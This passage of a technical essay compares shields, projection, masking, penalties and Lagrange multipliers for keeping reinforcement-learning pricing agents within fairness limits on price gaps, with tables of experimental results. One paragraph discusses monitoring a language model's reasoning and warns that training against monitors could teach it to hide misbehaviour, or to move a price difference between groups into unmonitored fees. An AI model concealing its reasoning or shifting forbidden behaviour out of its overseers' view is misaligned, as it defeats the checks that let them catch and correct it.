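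A fixed fallback price, such as the 5.50 for both groups mentioned earlier, is the simplest option because the firm needs to find only one permitted price and can explain the rule to anyone. Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone. All three kept the agent safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Training also went better when the agent received a penalty each time the shield intervened.

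Those results are weak evidence about prices. A good emergency action for a pendulum brings it back to where the agent wants it anyway, but a fixed fallback price of 5.50 has no such connection with revenue. A fallback can also become illegal. Keeping yesterday's price always satisfies a rate limit, but it breaks a new price cap set below that price.

Unlike masking, correcting a price after the agent chooses it doesn't require access to the inside of the policy. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield placed after the agent works even if the policy is already trained and fixed. A firm could put such a shield around a supplier's pricing software, or around a language model that writes its prices in an email.

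### The nearest permitted price

Qiao and colleagues use projection, which replaces a forbidden set of prices with the nearest permitted one. If the agent proposes prices p₁ to p_g for g groups, the shield solves

minimise (q₁ − p₁)² + … + (q_g − p_g)²
subject to |qᵢ − qⱼ| ≤ Δ for every pair of groups, and 1 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 10.

This is a quadratic program because it minimises a sum of squares under linear limits. Each pair of groups adds two limits and each group adds two more, so the program has 6 limits for two groups and 30 for five. Standard software solves problems of this size very quickly.

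The proof of compliance is short. Each limit is a linear inequality, so the prices that satisfy all of them form a closed, convex set. The set isn't empty, because equal prices always qualify. The posted prices are the point in this set that minimizes a sum of squares, and exactly one such point exists. The posted prices therefore satisfy every limit in every period, during training and afterwards, whatever the agent proposes.

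When the set of permitted prices is convex, only one permitted price can be closest to the agent's proposal, but the shield can ensure compliance without convexity. Suppose a rule requires any discount to be either zero or at least 10%. A proposed discount of 5% is equally close to zero and 10%, so the shield needs a way to break the tie, but either choice complies.

With two groups, the solution splits the excess gap equally between the two prices. The unconstrained best prices are 6.54 and 2.00, a gap of 4.54. If the maximum gap is 2, the excess is 2.54, so the shield lowers group 1's price by 1.27 and raises group 2's by 1.27. The resulting prices, 5.27 and 3.27, earn 5.26 per period. The best permitted prices earn 5.30, so the loss is under 1%.

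With a maximum gap of 1 between the two prices, the projection gives 4.77 and 3.77, which earn 4.82. The best permitted prices are 6.18 and 5.18, which earn 5.05, so the projection loses about 5%. Charging everybody 6.40 would also earn more than the projection, at 4.95.

The projection does worse here because it treats a price change of 1.00 as equally important for both groups, although the effect on revenue differs. Lowering group 1's price to 4.77 costs 0.61 per period. A seller limited to a gap of 1 does better by leaving group 1's price almost unchanged and losing most of group 2's sales. The projection can't do this because it keeps the average of the two prices at 4.27. The best permitted prices average 4.76 when the maximum gap is 2 and 5.68 when it is 1.

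These losses occur when a shield is added to an agent that trained without one. If the shield is present during training, the agent can learn to propose prices with a better average. For example, the shield turns a proposal of 7.68 and 3.68 into exactly 6.18 and 5.18. Qiao and colleagues therefore include the shield from the start and calculate the agent's reward from the prices that customers actually face.

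The shield can also use other rules for choosing a replacement. The table applies several of them to the proposal of 6.54 and 2.00, using the published demand curves.

| Replacement rule | Prices, maximum gap 2 | Revenue per period | Chance that group 2 buys | Prices, maximum gap 1 | Revenue per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best permitted prices | 5.76 and 3.76 | 5.30 | 15% | 6.18 and 5.18 | 5.05 |
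| Projection | 5.27 and 3.27 | 5.26 | 22% | 4.77 and 3.77 | 4.82 |
| Fixed fallback | 5.50 and 5.50 | 4.81 | 3% | 5.50 and 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Only raise the lower price | 6.54 and 4.54 | 5.21 | 7% | 6.54 and 5.54 | 5.03 |
| Only lower the higher price | 4.00 and 2.00 | 4.72 | 50% | 3.00 and 2.00 | 3.88 |

All of these prices comply, but they affect customers very differently. Projection narrows the gap partly by charging group 2 more, which cuts the number of its customers who buy by more than half. A shield that may only lower prices leaves no customer worse off than the agent's proposal would have, but it costs the seller 11% of the best permitted revenue at a gap of 2 and 23% at a gap of 1. Because the limit doesn't specify which customers should bear the cost of complying, whoever writes the replacement rule decides.

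Pranger and Könighofer suggest another option, which is to pick the permitted action that the agent's own critic values highest. This would find the prices in the first row of the table if the critic is accurate. A poor critic might lead to unprofitable prices, but they would still be legal.

Projection takes more computation as the number of groups grows. With 100 groups, the program has 10,100 limits and must be solved every period. If every pair of groups has the same maximum gap, Δ, all permitted prices fit in a window of that width, and the shield only has to find where the window should start. It raises prices below the window to the bottom edge and lowers prices above it to the top edge. At the best position, the total increase equals the total decrease. For proposed prices of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 and a maximum gap of 2, the window runs from 4 to 6, and the posted prices are 4, 4, 5, 6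 and 6.

For more complicated limits, Qiao and colleagues suggest giving similar groups the same price, or training a fast approximation of the projection. The approximation could be slightly wrong, so they would follow it with an exact check.

### A mask and a projection on the same agent

A battery experiment in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) separates the effects of masking and projection. The agent is trained to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, and every hour it chooses one of 21 charging or discharging levels. The battery must never be completely full or empty, and its power may change by at most 20% of the maximum from one hour to the next, much like a rate limit on a price.

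The mask removes infeasible levels before the agent chooses, and the projection corrects any that get through. Chen and colleagues switched these layers on and off in five trained versions of the agent, without retraining. The table shows the averages for New York market data from April to June 2020, with profit in dollars per two-week window.

| Layers switched on | Infeasible requests | Corrections by projection | Breaches of the rate limit | Profit |
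|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and projection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.04 |
| Mask only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.04 |
| Projection only | 2,259 | 2,259 | 0 | 17.28 |
| Neither | 2,257 | 0 | 23 | 14.31 |

Each version made 6,720 decisions, so about a third of the requests made without the mask were infeasible. The projection corrected all of them, so a log of only the executed actions would have shown no infeasible actions. With the mask on, there were no infeasible requests to correct, and removing the projection made no difference.

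The differences in profit are less informative because profit varied by about 10 dollars between the five versions, far more than the 0.76 that separates the first row from the third. The experiment doesn't show that a mask makes projection unnecessary. If a mask contains a mistake, a projection that applies the limits independently might catch it. Chen and colleagues avoid claiming a formal safety guarantee beyond the scenarios they tested.

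A pricing team can record the prices the agent proposes separately from the prices charged. If the agent proposes forbidden prices in a third of all periods, the team would want to find out why, even if no customer ever sees those prices.

### Guardrails on a whole price list

Some guardrails apply to a complete set of prices, and a firm can enforce them before launch. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)*, by Drissi, Ettl and colleagues (2026), describes a system that IBM researchers built with a major airline to price upgrades to premium seats. The system, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, estimates from about 43 million past transactions how likely customers are to buy at different prices, then searches for the most profitable set of pricing rules that satisfies all the airline's limits.

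Each market has a list of permitted prices, typically 10 to 25, based on past prices and the airline's judgement. The lowest and highest prices on the list act as a floor and a ceiling. Other limits govern how prices relate to each other. For example, upgrades can cost more closer to departure, and two one-way upgrades must not cost less than a round trip. The airline also keeps the predicted share of customers who upgrade close to its past level.

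Two further limits control how often prices fall or rise compared with the past. For price cuts, the limit is

L ≤ (past bookings for which the new price is lower) / (all past bookings covered) ≤ U.

With 10,000 past bookings, a lower bound L of 30% and an upper bound U of 60% (again invented for illustration), the new rules must cut the price for between 3,000 and 6,000 bookings. A similar limit applies to increases. These limits stop the system from raising almost every price when its demand estimates are too optimistic. But they count changes regardless of size, so a $5 increase counts the same as a $100 increase. Only the list of permitted prices limits the size of each increase.

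A shield that checks one booking at a time can't enforce such a share unless it keeps a running count. Drissi and colleagues' system can enforce it in advance because it chooses all the rules together and updates them weekly. The airline also allows at most 50 rules per market, few enough for its staff to read them all before launch. Customers' loyalty status and past spending help estimate demand, but the final rules use only details of the trip and the fare, such as the route and days until departure. Two people who book the same trip on the same terms therefore get the same upgrade price.

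In a 17-week pilot, upgrade revenue per booking rose by 6.9%. The airline couldn't run a randomised test, so the researchers compared its test markets with a weighted combination of other markets. The result is reasonable evidence that a pricing system can make money within many strict limits. The pilot didn't compare versions with and without the guardrails, so it doesn't show what each guardrail cost or prevented.

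Fixed rules can become outdated when customers' preferences change. *Non-Stationary Contextual Pricing with Safety Constraints* (Baby, Xu and Wang, 2023) studies a seller who keeps learning while obeying hard limits. For each customer, the seller observes some features of the situation, posts a price and finds out only whether the customer bought. The pricing strategy must always come from a fixed convex set, which represents safety, ethical or legal restrictions.

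Their algorithm never leaves this set, and they prove a limit on its regret, measured here against the best permitted strategy for the conditions at each sale. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than

d³ · T^(1/3) · C^(2/3),

where T is the number of sales, d is the number of features and C measures how much the best strategy changes in total. If C stays the same, eight times as many sales only double the total regret, so the average loss per sale falls to a quarter.

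This is much faster than the T^(4/5) rate for the fairness limits described earlier, but there the seller had to learn the limit itself from sales, because the permitted gap was a fraction of the gap that an unrestricted seller would choose. Baby and colleagues assume that the limits are known from the start and that customers' valuations follow a simple formula with a known type of random noise. Their guarantee also weakens as the market becomes less stable. If preferences keep changing at a constant rate, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound on regret. The seller still obeys every limit, but the proof no longer shows that its prices get closer to the best permitted ones.

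## Do penalties fail where shields hold? The experiments

*Fairness-Constrained Dynamic Pricing via Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the two-group market, is the most direct test of the three methods on prices. Qiao and colleagues added each safeguard separately to the same learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, and ran each trained policy through 1,000 simulated seasons. The shielded agent never broke the limit and came close to the best possible revenue. The agent with a penalty never broke it either, but earned less. The agent with a Lagrange multiplier broke it in most periods in some tests and lost a lot of revenue in others.

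This is weaker evidence against penalties than it seems, mainly because the penalty agent also had a shield.

### Three agents in two markets

All three agents used the same networks, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They differed in what happened when the agent proposed a gap above the maximum:

- With the shield, the system posts the nearest permitted prices.
- With the penalty, the system posts the fallback price of 5.50 to everybody and charges the agent for the excess gap it proposed.
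- With the multiplier (the "Lagrangian" agent), customers face the forbidden prices. In every period, the reward is revenue minus λ times the largest gap between any two groups, and training adjusts λ.

The second market has five groups, 120 units and 30 periods. It keeps the two original groups and adds three with demand parameters (a, b) of (3, 0.8), (4, 0.7) and (6, 0.5). Qiao and colleagues had no exact solution to compare with, but the pencil-and-paper method from the two-group market still works because 120 units almost never run out at sensible prices. With a maximum gap of 2, the best plan charges group 1 about 6.54, group 5 about 6.65 and the other three groups 4.65, which brings in roughly 482 per season. The five-group figures under "best possible" come from this calculation, and the rest are the published results.

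| Market | Maximum gap | Best possible | Shield | Penalty | Lagrangian | Lagrangian violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 1 | 151.34 | 149.67 | 146.09 | 149.07 | 8% |
| Two groups | 2 | 159.04 | 155.95 | 148.49 | 162.38 | 62% |
| Two groups | 3 | 168.61 | 162.56 | 151.98 | 163.83 | 38% |
| Five groups | 1 | about 457 | 441.30 | 416.61 | 431.79 | 0 |
| Five groups | 2 | about 482 | 472.33 | 417.19 | 437.29 | 0 |
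| Five groups | 3 | about 503 | 486.61 | 425.13 | 505.38 | 88% |

The shielded agent finished between 1% and 4% below the best possible revenue in all six settings. With five groups and no limit, the same algorithm earned 516.04, about 6% below the best possible revenue of 551. So the shield didn't make learning harder here, and may have made it easier by leaving fewer prices to search.

These percentages make every method look better than it is, because a seller can do fairly well by charging everyone the same price. A single price of 6.40 earns 148.5 with two groups, and a single price of 5.90 earns about 426 with five. If prices can differ by up to 2, a perfect agent earns another 10.5 with two groups and 57 with five. The shielded agent captured about 70% of that extra revenue with two groups and 80% with five. The Lagrangian agent captured 20% with five groups, and the penalty agent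 captured none in either market.

The results for a maximum gap of 1 in the small market are much less informative. The best possible revenue there is only about 3 above what a single price earns, and randomness in who buys gives each published average a standard error of about 0.5. The difference between 149.67 for the shield and 149.07 for the Lagrangian is too small to distinguish from chance.

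### Why the penalty agent kept its prices together

The penalty of 1 per unit of excess is well above the 0.338 that is enough to deter violations in the small market, so the penalty agent's best policy is the right one, a steady gap of 2. The agent didn't find that policy, and its revenue of 148.49 is almost exactly what a single price of 6.40 earns. Qiao and colleagues call penalties overly conservative and observe that the agent kept its prices close together however loose the limit was.

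Noise in soft actor-critic's prices is part of the explanation. The algorithm adds a bonus for unpredictable prices to revenue, with a weight α of 0.1 throughout. Near the best price, revenue falls off like a parabola with curvature k, so revenue plus bonus is highest when the price has a standard deviation of √(α/k). At the unconstrained best prices, k is about 0.45 for group 1 and 0.50 for group 2. Each group's price therefore has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, and the gap between the two prices has a standard deviation of about 0.65.

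An agent that aims for a gap of exactly 2 will overshoot half the time. Each time it overshoots, it earns 4.81 at the fallback price instead of about 5.30, and it also incurs the charge. The table shows the effect on the agent's average score, calculated from the demand curves without the bonus.

| Gap the agent aims for | Revenue per period with exact prices | Score per period with noisy prices |
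|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.95 | 4.91 |
| 0.5 | 4.99 | 4.95 |
| 1 | 5.05 | 4.98 |
| 1.5 | 5.15 | 4.93 |
| 2 | 5.30 | 4.70 |

With this much noise, the best gap to aim for is about 1, and a gap of 2 is the worst choice in the table. Prices are noisier early in training, and if each has a standard deviation of 1, equal prices score about as well as any gap.

The agent could narrow its spread near the limit and give up some of the bonus. But it would first have to learn that a wider gap earns more, and the effect is hard to detect. Moving from equal prices to a gap of 1 adds about 0.07 per period, while chance variation in who buys shifts revenue by about 2.8 in either direction.

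When the agent proposes forbidden prices, customers see the fallback price of 5.50 instead, so the agent also learns nothing about how they would have responded to its proposal. The only part of its reward that depends on the proposal is the charge, which shrinks as the proposed prices get closer together, whatever their level. The agent therefore learns to narrow the gap long before it learns which prices sell.

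This gets much worse with more groups. If an untrained agent draws prices uniformly from 1 to 10, its proposals stay within a maximum gap of 2 about 40% of the time with two groups and 1% of the time with five. With five groups and a maximum gap of 1, about one proposal in 1,440 meets the limit, or one every 48 seasons. Until the charge has brought the proposed prices closer together, the agent learns from a market in which nearly every price is 5.50.

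The published policies fit this account. With five groups and a maximum gap of 2, the penalty agent proposed forbidden prices in many states, so the fallback set the price there. The agent earned 417.19, less than the 424.5 earned by charging 5.50 in every period. With a maximum gap of 1, the agent charged groups 1 and 5 less than groups 3 and 4, even though groups 1 and 5 tolerate the highest prices.

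Projection avoids both problems. An agent that proposes too large a gap still posts a gap of exactly 2, so it loses nothing by staying close to the limit. Different proposals usually lead to different posted prices, so the agent learns something about demand in nearly every period.

### Why the multiplier either allowed violations or cost revenue

With two groups and a maximum gap of 2, the Lagrangian agent earned 162.38, more than any policy that keeps to the limit can earn, and exceeded the limit in 62% of periods. Its earnings are almost the same as those of the alternating policy calculated earlier, the best policy under an *average* gap of 2, which earns 162.3 and uses a forbidden gap in 57% or 58% of periods. The agent may have learned something like that policy, but a gap that stays around 2.3 would earn about as much, so the averages alone aren't enough to tell.

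Qiao and colleagues describe the Lagrangian agent as either too aggressive or too cautious, and they blame the difficulty of calibrating λ when the critic's estimates are noisy. Their reward formula produces the same two outcomes even without noise, though noise may well contribute. The formula applies the λ penalty to the whole gap, not only to the part above the limit. As calculated earlier, no value of λ then makes a steady gap of 2 the best choice, so better calibration wouldn't have helped.

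The rule for updating the multiplier has a problem of its own. As printed, it is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · max(0, largest gap − Δ),

where Δ is the maximum gap and η the step size. The added term is never negative, so λ can rise but, unlike an ordinary multiplier, can't fall. If the training code follows the printed formula, the agent can't recover from an overreaction.

An agent that breaks the limit in 62% of test periods was presumably also breaking it late in training. Every violation pushes λ up, so λ was still climbing when training stopped. The 162.38 therefore comes from an unfinished process, and a longer run might well have ended with equal prices and revenue near 148.5.

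It also suggests why five groups made the agent so cautious. Suppose the agent sets the same average price for every group, but each price varies with a standard deviation of a little under 0.5. With two groups, the gap exceeds 1 by chance in about 12% of periods. Five groups give ten pairs of prices to compare, and the largest gap exceeds 1 in more than half of all periods. The multiplier would keep rising even though the average prices were equal, until the penalty had removed most of the randomness and most of the useful price differences.

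The violation rate was highest with five groups and a maximum gap of 3, where the agent broke the limit in 88% of 30,000 test periods and earned 505.38. The best prices within the limit earn about 503, so breaking it gained the seller almost nothing. With two groups and the same limit, the agent broke it in 38% of periods and earned about 5 less than the best prices within the limit.

### When stock is scarce

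A sensitivity analysis repeats the comparison with less stock. The table gives revenue per season, with the Lagrangian agent's violation rate in the last column.

| Market and stock | Maximum gap | Best possible | Shield | Penalty | Lagrangian | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10 units | 1 | 90.39 | 87.25 | 85.28 | 86.42 | 57% |
| Two groups, 10 units | 2 | 90.68 | 88.45 | 86.61 | 86.17 | 28% |
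| Two groups, 10 units | 3 | 90.72 | 89.32 | 87.13 | 86.25 | 12% |
| Two groups, 25 units | 1 | 149.98 | 147.41 | 142.99 | 146.98 | 0 |
| Two groups, 25 units | 2 | 153.73 | 151.45 | 143.25 | 149.82 | 23% |
| Two groups, 25 units | 3 | 157.16 | 153.42 | 143.63 | 153.75 | 33% |
| Five groups, 30 units | 1 | – | 291.41 | 290.81 | 258.57 | 0 |
| Five groups, 30 units | 2 | – | 291.39 | 291.26 | 261.11 | 0 |
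| Five groups, 30 units | 3 | – | 291.98 | 291.16 | 262.82 | 0 |
| Five groups, 70 units | 1 | – | 435.62 | 397.67 | 426.93 | 0 |
| Five groups, 70 units | 2 | – | 447.38 | 413.02 | 431.68 | 0 |
| Five groups, 70 units | 3 | – | 459.33 | 420.19 | 445.12 | 0 |

In all 18 settings across the two tables, the shielded agent earned the most of any agent that kept to the limit.

The rows with very little stock are the most revealing, because the limit hardly affects the best possible revenue there. With 10 units and two groups, the seller earns the most by selling almost everything to group 1 at around 9.50, and loosening the maximum gap from 1 to 3 adds only 0.33. The Lagrangian agent still broke the tightest limit in 57% of periods, and it earned less than the shielded agent, which complied. The possible gain in revenue is too small to explain these violations. More likely, sales give the agent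 very little information about group 2's price when stock is this short. A group 2 customer buys about once in 670 visits at 8.50 and about once in 90 at 6.50.

With 30 units and five groups, charging everybody the top price of 10 earns about 292 and satisfies every limit, because there is no price gap. The shielded agent and the penalty agent both came within about 1 of that figure. This is the only setting where the penalty agent does well, and also the one where keeping prices together is the right policy. The Lagrangian agent earned a tenth less, roughly what it would get by selling all 30 units at 8.70. Equal prices of 10 would have incurred no penalty, so the shortfall came from failing to learn the right price level, not from a trade-off between revenue and fairness.

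### The penalty agent had a shield of its own

Pranger and Könighofer define a "post-shield" as a component that checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The simplest replacement they list is a single fixed safe action, and the fallback price of 5.50 is one. The experiment therefore compares two shields, one that projects and one that substitutes a fixed price and penalizes the agent when it does so.

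No agent in the experiment had only a penalty, so we can't learn anything about penalties from the penalty agent's zero violations. The system would have recorded none even if the agent had proposed forbidden prices in every period. The agent's low revenue is almost as uninformative, because the fallback caused much of it.

The settings weren't tuned either. The weight was 1 in both markets, and Qiao and colleagues describe the fallback price as chosen arbitrarily from the permitted prices. With 10 units of stock, a unit sold at a fallback price of 5.50 brings in little more than half of what it could fetch. With a fallback of 6.40 in the main two-group market, the agent would have lost less when it exceeded the limit.

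Another weakness is that the article gives one result per method and setting and mentions no repeated training runs. Using 1,000 test seasons averages out random variation in who buys, but it doesn't tell us whether a second training run would have produced the same policy. Repeated runs matter for these algorithms because in Razumovskiy and Karenin's experiments, some runs of one algorithm came close to the best method in a two-product market, while others finished far lower.

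A fair test would vary the override and the penalty independently. It would compare six agents: one with no override, one with a fixed fallback, one with a projection, and a second version of each with a penalty on the excess. The agents with no override would need to post their forbidden prices to simulated customers so that the experimenters could count violations. The test would need perhaps ten training runs per agent and a range of penalty sizes, and it should report violations in training separately from those in testing. For the Lagrangian agent, the multiplier should apply only to the excess and be free to decrease.

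The earlier calculation gives a rough forecast for a plain penalty. Without the fallback, an overshoot incurs only the charge, and an agent with the same noise and a charge of 1 does best by aiming for a gap of about 1.6. If it then posts exact prices in the tests, it breaks no limit and earns about 155 per season, compared with 155.95 for the actual shielded agent. A real learner would probably earn somewhat less, but I still expect most of the published revenue difference between the penalty and the shield to disappear in such a test.

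The difference in training would remain. By the same calculation, the agent with a plain penalty would break the limit in about a quarter of all periods while it learned. These violations harm nobody in a simulator, but they are the strongest reason in these results to prefer a shield in a live shop or for an agent that keeps learning after launch.

These results also come from one seller in a synthetic market. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out rival sellers, multiple products, and customers who wait for a lower price or pretend to belong to a group that is charged less. The projection would still block forbidden gaps if these were added, but any of them could change how much revenue each method earns.

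### The same penalty with different learners

Razumovskiy and Karenin did test plain penalties on pricing agents, but for a different kind of limit. In one of their markets, a seller has six units each of two identical products and must take in at least 12 by the end of period 7. If it falls short, it loses four times the shortfall. They tested three common learning algorithms and dynamic programming with estimated demand under this penalty.

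Dynamic programming met the target with high probability. A2C met it 11% less often. PPO missed it almost half the time, and DQN most of the time. The penalty was the same in all four cases, so its size can't fully explain the misses.

By a rough calculation, PPO met its target about as often as one would expect from an agent that ignored the penalty. If the season has ten periods, as in another of the paper's tests, expected demand for each product in this market at price p in period t is (2 − p)(1 + t/10). To sell six units of each product over the season, a seller with no target would charge about 1.61 throughout. It would take in about 12.2 on average by the end of period 7, so it would miss a target of 12 nearly half the time by chance.

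The algorithms ran with their default settings, and some tuning might have helped. Dynamic programming had an advantage because it computed the expected penalty directly, while the others had to learn it through trial and error. But it took about 20 minutes to run, compared with 22 seconds for PPO.

These results support the view that a penalty's effectiveness is limited by how well the learner can respond to it. They don't favour shields, though, because whether revenue reaches 12 by period 7 depends on who buys, and no check on a proposed price could guarantee it.

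### Shields compared with each other

In the pendulum and drone benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, replacement did best and an extra penalty helped. This seems to contradict the pricing results, where the agent with a replacement price and an extra penalty did worst, or close to it, in most settings.

The choice of replacement probably accounts for much of this, since a fixed price of 5.50 does little to raise revenue. Krasowski and colleagues also consider replacing the action with a randomly chosen permitted one. In a shop, that would show the agent how customers respond to many permitted prices, which a fixed price cannot do. It would also subject customers to random prices, which a firm might accept in a simulator but avoid outside one.

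Masking might suit price gaps better than either study suggests. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing method for masking a continuous range of actions, so they proposed one that rescales the agent's choice to fit inside the permitted set. In general, the hard part is computing that set quickly for each state. With a maximum price gap, the set never changes, so Qiao and colleagues could easily have added a masking agent to their comparison.

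More recent work tends to combine a penalty with a shield. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots whose surroundings could change without warning, for example in friction or gravity. During training, a safety term steers the policy away from actions with high expected costs. Once the robot is running, a shield takes several candidate actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and discards those that come too close to danger. The shield widens its safety margin when its recent predictions have been poor.

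The safety term is zero for any policy that never causes a violation, so it doesn't distort the choice among safe policies. A penalty on the excess price gap has the same property. Kwon and colleagues add the shield because, they say, the safety term alone can't ensure safety once conditions differ from those in training. The combination gave a better balance of reward and safety than the methods they compared it with. But their shield relies on predictions, and the guarantee they prove covers the average rate of violations, not each step. A firm can guarantee a limit on the price gap at every step, because it can calculate the gap without predicting anything. For a limit on queues or customer losses, a guarantee on the average rate may be the best available.

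A penalty also applies only to behaviour that gets detected. Google monitors the written reasoning of its language model Gemini 4 Argon for signs of misbehaviour. According to the company's safety report, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training the model directly against these monitors so that the reasoning stays useful for spotting problems. A model penalised for what its reasoning reveals might learn to reveal less without behaving any better. The two-group agent cannot hide an excessive price gap, because a program that computes the gap between two posted prices will catch every excess. But if a language model also sets delivery fees and hands out coupons, and the penalty covers only list prices, training may teach it to move the difference between groups into the fees.

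## What a shield costs and what it hides

In those experiments, the shielded agent committed no violations and earned most of the available revenue. But a seller can't tell from either figure what the agent would do if the shield failed, or how much of the cost of compliance fell on customers.

### The agent never learns the rule

After training, Qiao and colleagues plotted the prices that their shielded agent proposed before the projection corrected them. The proposals showed no tendency to stay within the maximum gap. The researchers had expected this, because the shield enforces the limit and the reward does not include it.

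Projection also makes it hard for the agent to learn the limit by accident. With a maximum gap of 2, the shield keeps the average of the two proposed prices and narrows the gap to 2. Proposals of 5.76 and 3.76, of 6.76 and 2.76, and of 7.76 and 1.76 all lead to the same posted prices and the same revenue. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". The agent can't tell such proposals apart, so it can't learn from training how far over the limit it has gone. Soft actor-critic probably makes this worse. Its bonus for unpredictability applies to the proposals, so the agent can earn the bonus by scattering them across forbidden gaps without losing revenue.

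If the shield then failed, the agent might post prices of 7.26 and 2.26. That gap of 5 is wider than the 4.54 a seller with no limit would choose. The agent would also earn 5.74 per period, up from 5.30, so anyone watching only the sales figures would mistake the failure for an improvement.

An older experiment, reported in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), measured what happens without the shield. The researchers trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a collision loses the game. The shield estimated the risk of a collision over the next few moves and blocked moves that were too risky. Two of the agents had what the researchers call an "informed" shield, meaning they also lost 100 points for every blocked move, as much as for losing a game. The table gives wins per 1,000 games for agents with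 a reckless style of play.

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
| The same shield, with a charge | 776 | 919 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 50%, with a charge | 741 | 925 |

When the agents were tested without a shield, the one that had trained without one did best and collided least. An agent that trains behind a shield never experiences a collision, so dangerous moves look harmless to it. The penalty reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty applies to moves that might lead to a crash later, which makes the actual danger harder to learn. A price gap breaks the limit in the same period the agent proposes it, so a penalty should teach a pricing agent more than it taught the Snake agents.

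### Keeping the shield on

The last column of the table shows that, with the shield on, each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 games, a spread that chance could easily produce.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a permanent shield need not lower the best result an agent can reach. They treat the shield as part of the environment and require two things of it. If φ(s, a) is the action that the shield carries out when the agent proposes a in state s, and A(s) is the set of permitted actions, then

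φ(s, a) is always in A(s), and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is in A(s).

The shield always returns a permitted action and leaves permitted proposals unchanged. A pricing agent can therefore still follow any permitted policy, and no other policy can reach customers, so the best policy behind the shield is the best permitted policy. On a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with a shield had no violations and did at least as well as agents without one.

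The theorem describes where training ends if it converges in a market that doesn't change over time, but not how long that takes. The fixed fallback price of 5.50 also meets both conditions, yet the agent trained with it (and with a charge) earned 417 in the five-group market, compared with 472 for projection. So the theorem shows that shields don't inevitably cost revenue, but a seller still has to choose a replacement rule that lets the agent learn.

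Two papers from autumn 2026 build on the same idea for robots. *FAITH* (2026) uses a policy that learns only from the task reward and a separate filter that learns safety from stored experience. The filter keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe moments so it doesn't forget them as the policy improves. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies train with the same filter they will later run with, and they learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

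That last result seems to contradict the behavior of the pricing agent, which never learned to avoid them. The two probably differ because an override disrupts a robot's task, while the pricing agent loses nothing when the shield corrects 7.76 and 1.76, since it gets exactly the prices it would have chosen anyway.

### Charging for each override

A seller can give the agent a reason to care. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes charges that are the same for every correction and charges that grow with its size. The second kind is more informative, because a larger correction means that the proposal was further from safe. In the two-group market, the reward could be

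r − α · max(0, proposed gap − 2),

where r is the revenue from the posted prices and α is the charge.

A penalty alone needed a weight above 0.338 to outweigh the extra revenue from forbidden price gaps. When a projection replaces forbidden prices with permitted ones, proposing a forbidden gap brings in no extra revenue, so any positive penalty makes a permitted proposal the best choice, provided that the agent proposes exact prices.

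An agent with noisy prices has to trade off revenue against overrides. Suppose the proposed gap varies with a standard deviation of 0.65, as estimated earlier for soft actor-critic. With a charge of 0.05, the agent's best target gap is about 2.65, and the shield corrects about 85% of its proposals. With a charge of 1, the best target is about 1.4 and the shield corrects about 16%, but revenue falls by roughly 4 per season because many of the posted gaps are narrower than they need to be. The charge is worth the lost revenue if the shield might fail or if the seller wants to learn from the remaining overrides.

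### Every limit becomes a target

Qiao and colleagues found that with a maximum gap of 2, both the exact solution and the shielded agent set a gap of 2 in most states. They regard this as a strength because it brings in the most revenue.

When the limit binds, the best permitted prices differ by exactly 2. If the gap were smaller, the seller could move either price slightly up or down and still comply. For those prices to be the best, none of these changes could raise revenue, so both revenue curves would have to be flat there. Each curve is flat at only one price, 6.54 for one and 2.00 for the other, and the limit forbids that pair. The limit doesn't bind when, for example, stock is so scarce that the seller wants high prices for everybody anyway.

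This matters most when the limit is a rough guess at what is fair. A manager who thinks customers might tolerate a gap of 2 would probably stay well below it most of the time, but an agent will post a gap of 2 every day. If the firm estimates the tolerable gap at 2, with a standard error of 0.3, there is an even chance that customers already resent a gap of 2. To be 95% sure they don't, the firm has to set the limit at about 1.5, which costs about 4.5 per season, or 3% of revenue. That seems cheap for a margin of safety, but the firm has to add the margin deliberately.

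With five groups, the agent also finds the pattern of prices that earns the most within the limit. The shielded agent charged groups 1 and 5 almost the same high price, charged groups 3 and 4 almost the same low price, and varied group 2's price over the season. In the solution worked out by hand, two groups pay about 6.6 and the other three pay 4.65, so six of the ten pairs of groups are at or within about 0.1 of the maximum gap. Someone who wrote "no two groups may differ by more than 2" may have expected small, scattered differences, but would get a two-tier price list.

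### Who pays for compliance

The two-group market shows that limiting the price gap can hurt customers. A maximum gap of 2 lowers group 1's price from 6.54 to 5.76 but raises group 2's from 2.00 to 3.76, which reduces group 2's chance of buying from 50% to 15%.

The table compares the best permitted prices under several limits with the prices of an unrestricted seller. Surplus is again the average amount by which customers value the product above its price. Changes are per period, and the total weights customer and seller gains equally. Some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

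| Maximum gap | Prices | Chance that group 2 buys | Group 1's surplus | Group 2's surplus | Seller's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.26 and 2.26 | 43% | +0.21 | −0.12 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 5.83 and 2.83 | 30% | +0.56 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 5.76 and 3.76 | 15% | +0.62 | −0.53 | −0.58 | −0.49 |
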